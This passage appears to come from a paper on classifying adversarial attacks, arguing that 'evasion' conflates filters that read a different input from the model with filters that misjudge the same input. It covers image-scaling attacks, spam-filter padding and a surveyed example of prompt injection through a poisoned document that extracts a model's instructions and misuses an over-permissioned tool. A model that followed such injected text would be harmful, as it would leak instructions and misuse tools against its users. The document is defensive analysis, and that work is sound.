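The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists three promising defences against evasion: adversarial training, randomized smoothing, which classifies an image under many random disturbances, and formal proofs about a network's output. All three make the classifier more stable when its input changes slightly. In an image-scaling attack, however, the classifier receives a completely different picture and labels that picture correctly, so a more stable classifier gives the same answer. A better scaling method stops the attack but does little against an adversarial example aimed at the classifier itself. Someone who applied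 the taxonomy's advice on evasion to a scaling attack would therefore use a lot of computing power on training and remain exposed.

Spam filters provide a second pair of examples, both of which NIST and MITRE would classify as evasion. The good words in Lowd and Meek's attack were visible to the recipient, and retraining the filter restored its accuracy. The padding in the phishing campaign that Barracuda described was invisible. Removing invisible text before scoring a message stops that padding immediately but has no effect on visible words.

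The split also affects how a company spends its money. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 harmful documents got past a filter in a year. Retesting shows that 400 passed because the filter read a different version of the text from the one the model read, and 600 because it read the same version but misjudged it. Retraining that halves the errors of judgement would leave 700 misses, while giving the filter the same text as the model would leave 600. A company that logs all 1,000 simply as "evasion" can't tell from its records which fix would prevent more misses. The estimate covers only last year's attacks, and attackers may switch to whichever method still works.

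The objection does hold for finer splits. Ptacek and Newsham's distinction between insertion and evasion explains how the attacks work, but a monitor that reads traffic exactly as the server does stops both. Similarly, a scanner that reads files as the destination program does stops both of the attacks Jana and Shmatikov distinguish: chameleon attacks, which misrepresent a file's type, and werewolf attacks, which misrepresent its structure.

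Nor does the category matter for limits on what a model may do, which hold whether the payload was hidden, encoded or politely worded.

More categories would also be harder to apply consistently. Some of the six cases already have two plausible places in ATLAS. If two analysts file the same incident differently, the totals mean little, and splitting each technique again would make such disagreements more common.

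In their survey, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang instead treat attack names as overlapping and record several properties of each attack, including the life-cycle stage, the attacker's access and the security goal at stake. Their example is an injection that arrives in a poisoned document, is disguised with odd characters, makes the model reveal its instructions and then misuses a tool that has too many permissions. A single label would leave out most of these details. They also point out that "poisoning" can mean tampering with training data, a database the model searches, a tool's description or the model's stored memory, and that each calls for different protection.

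They also ask which trust boundary failed, which is close to asking which component erred. An incident record could add two entries to theirs, one naming the component that erred and one stating whether it had the same data as the system it protected. For the poisoned document, the record would then show that a data filter read the right text but misjudged it, and that the model was then trained on it. The filter's developer and the team that trains the model could each find the part that concerns them without agreeing on whether to call the attack poisoning or evasion.
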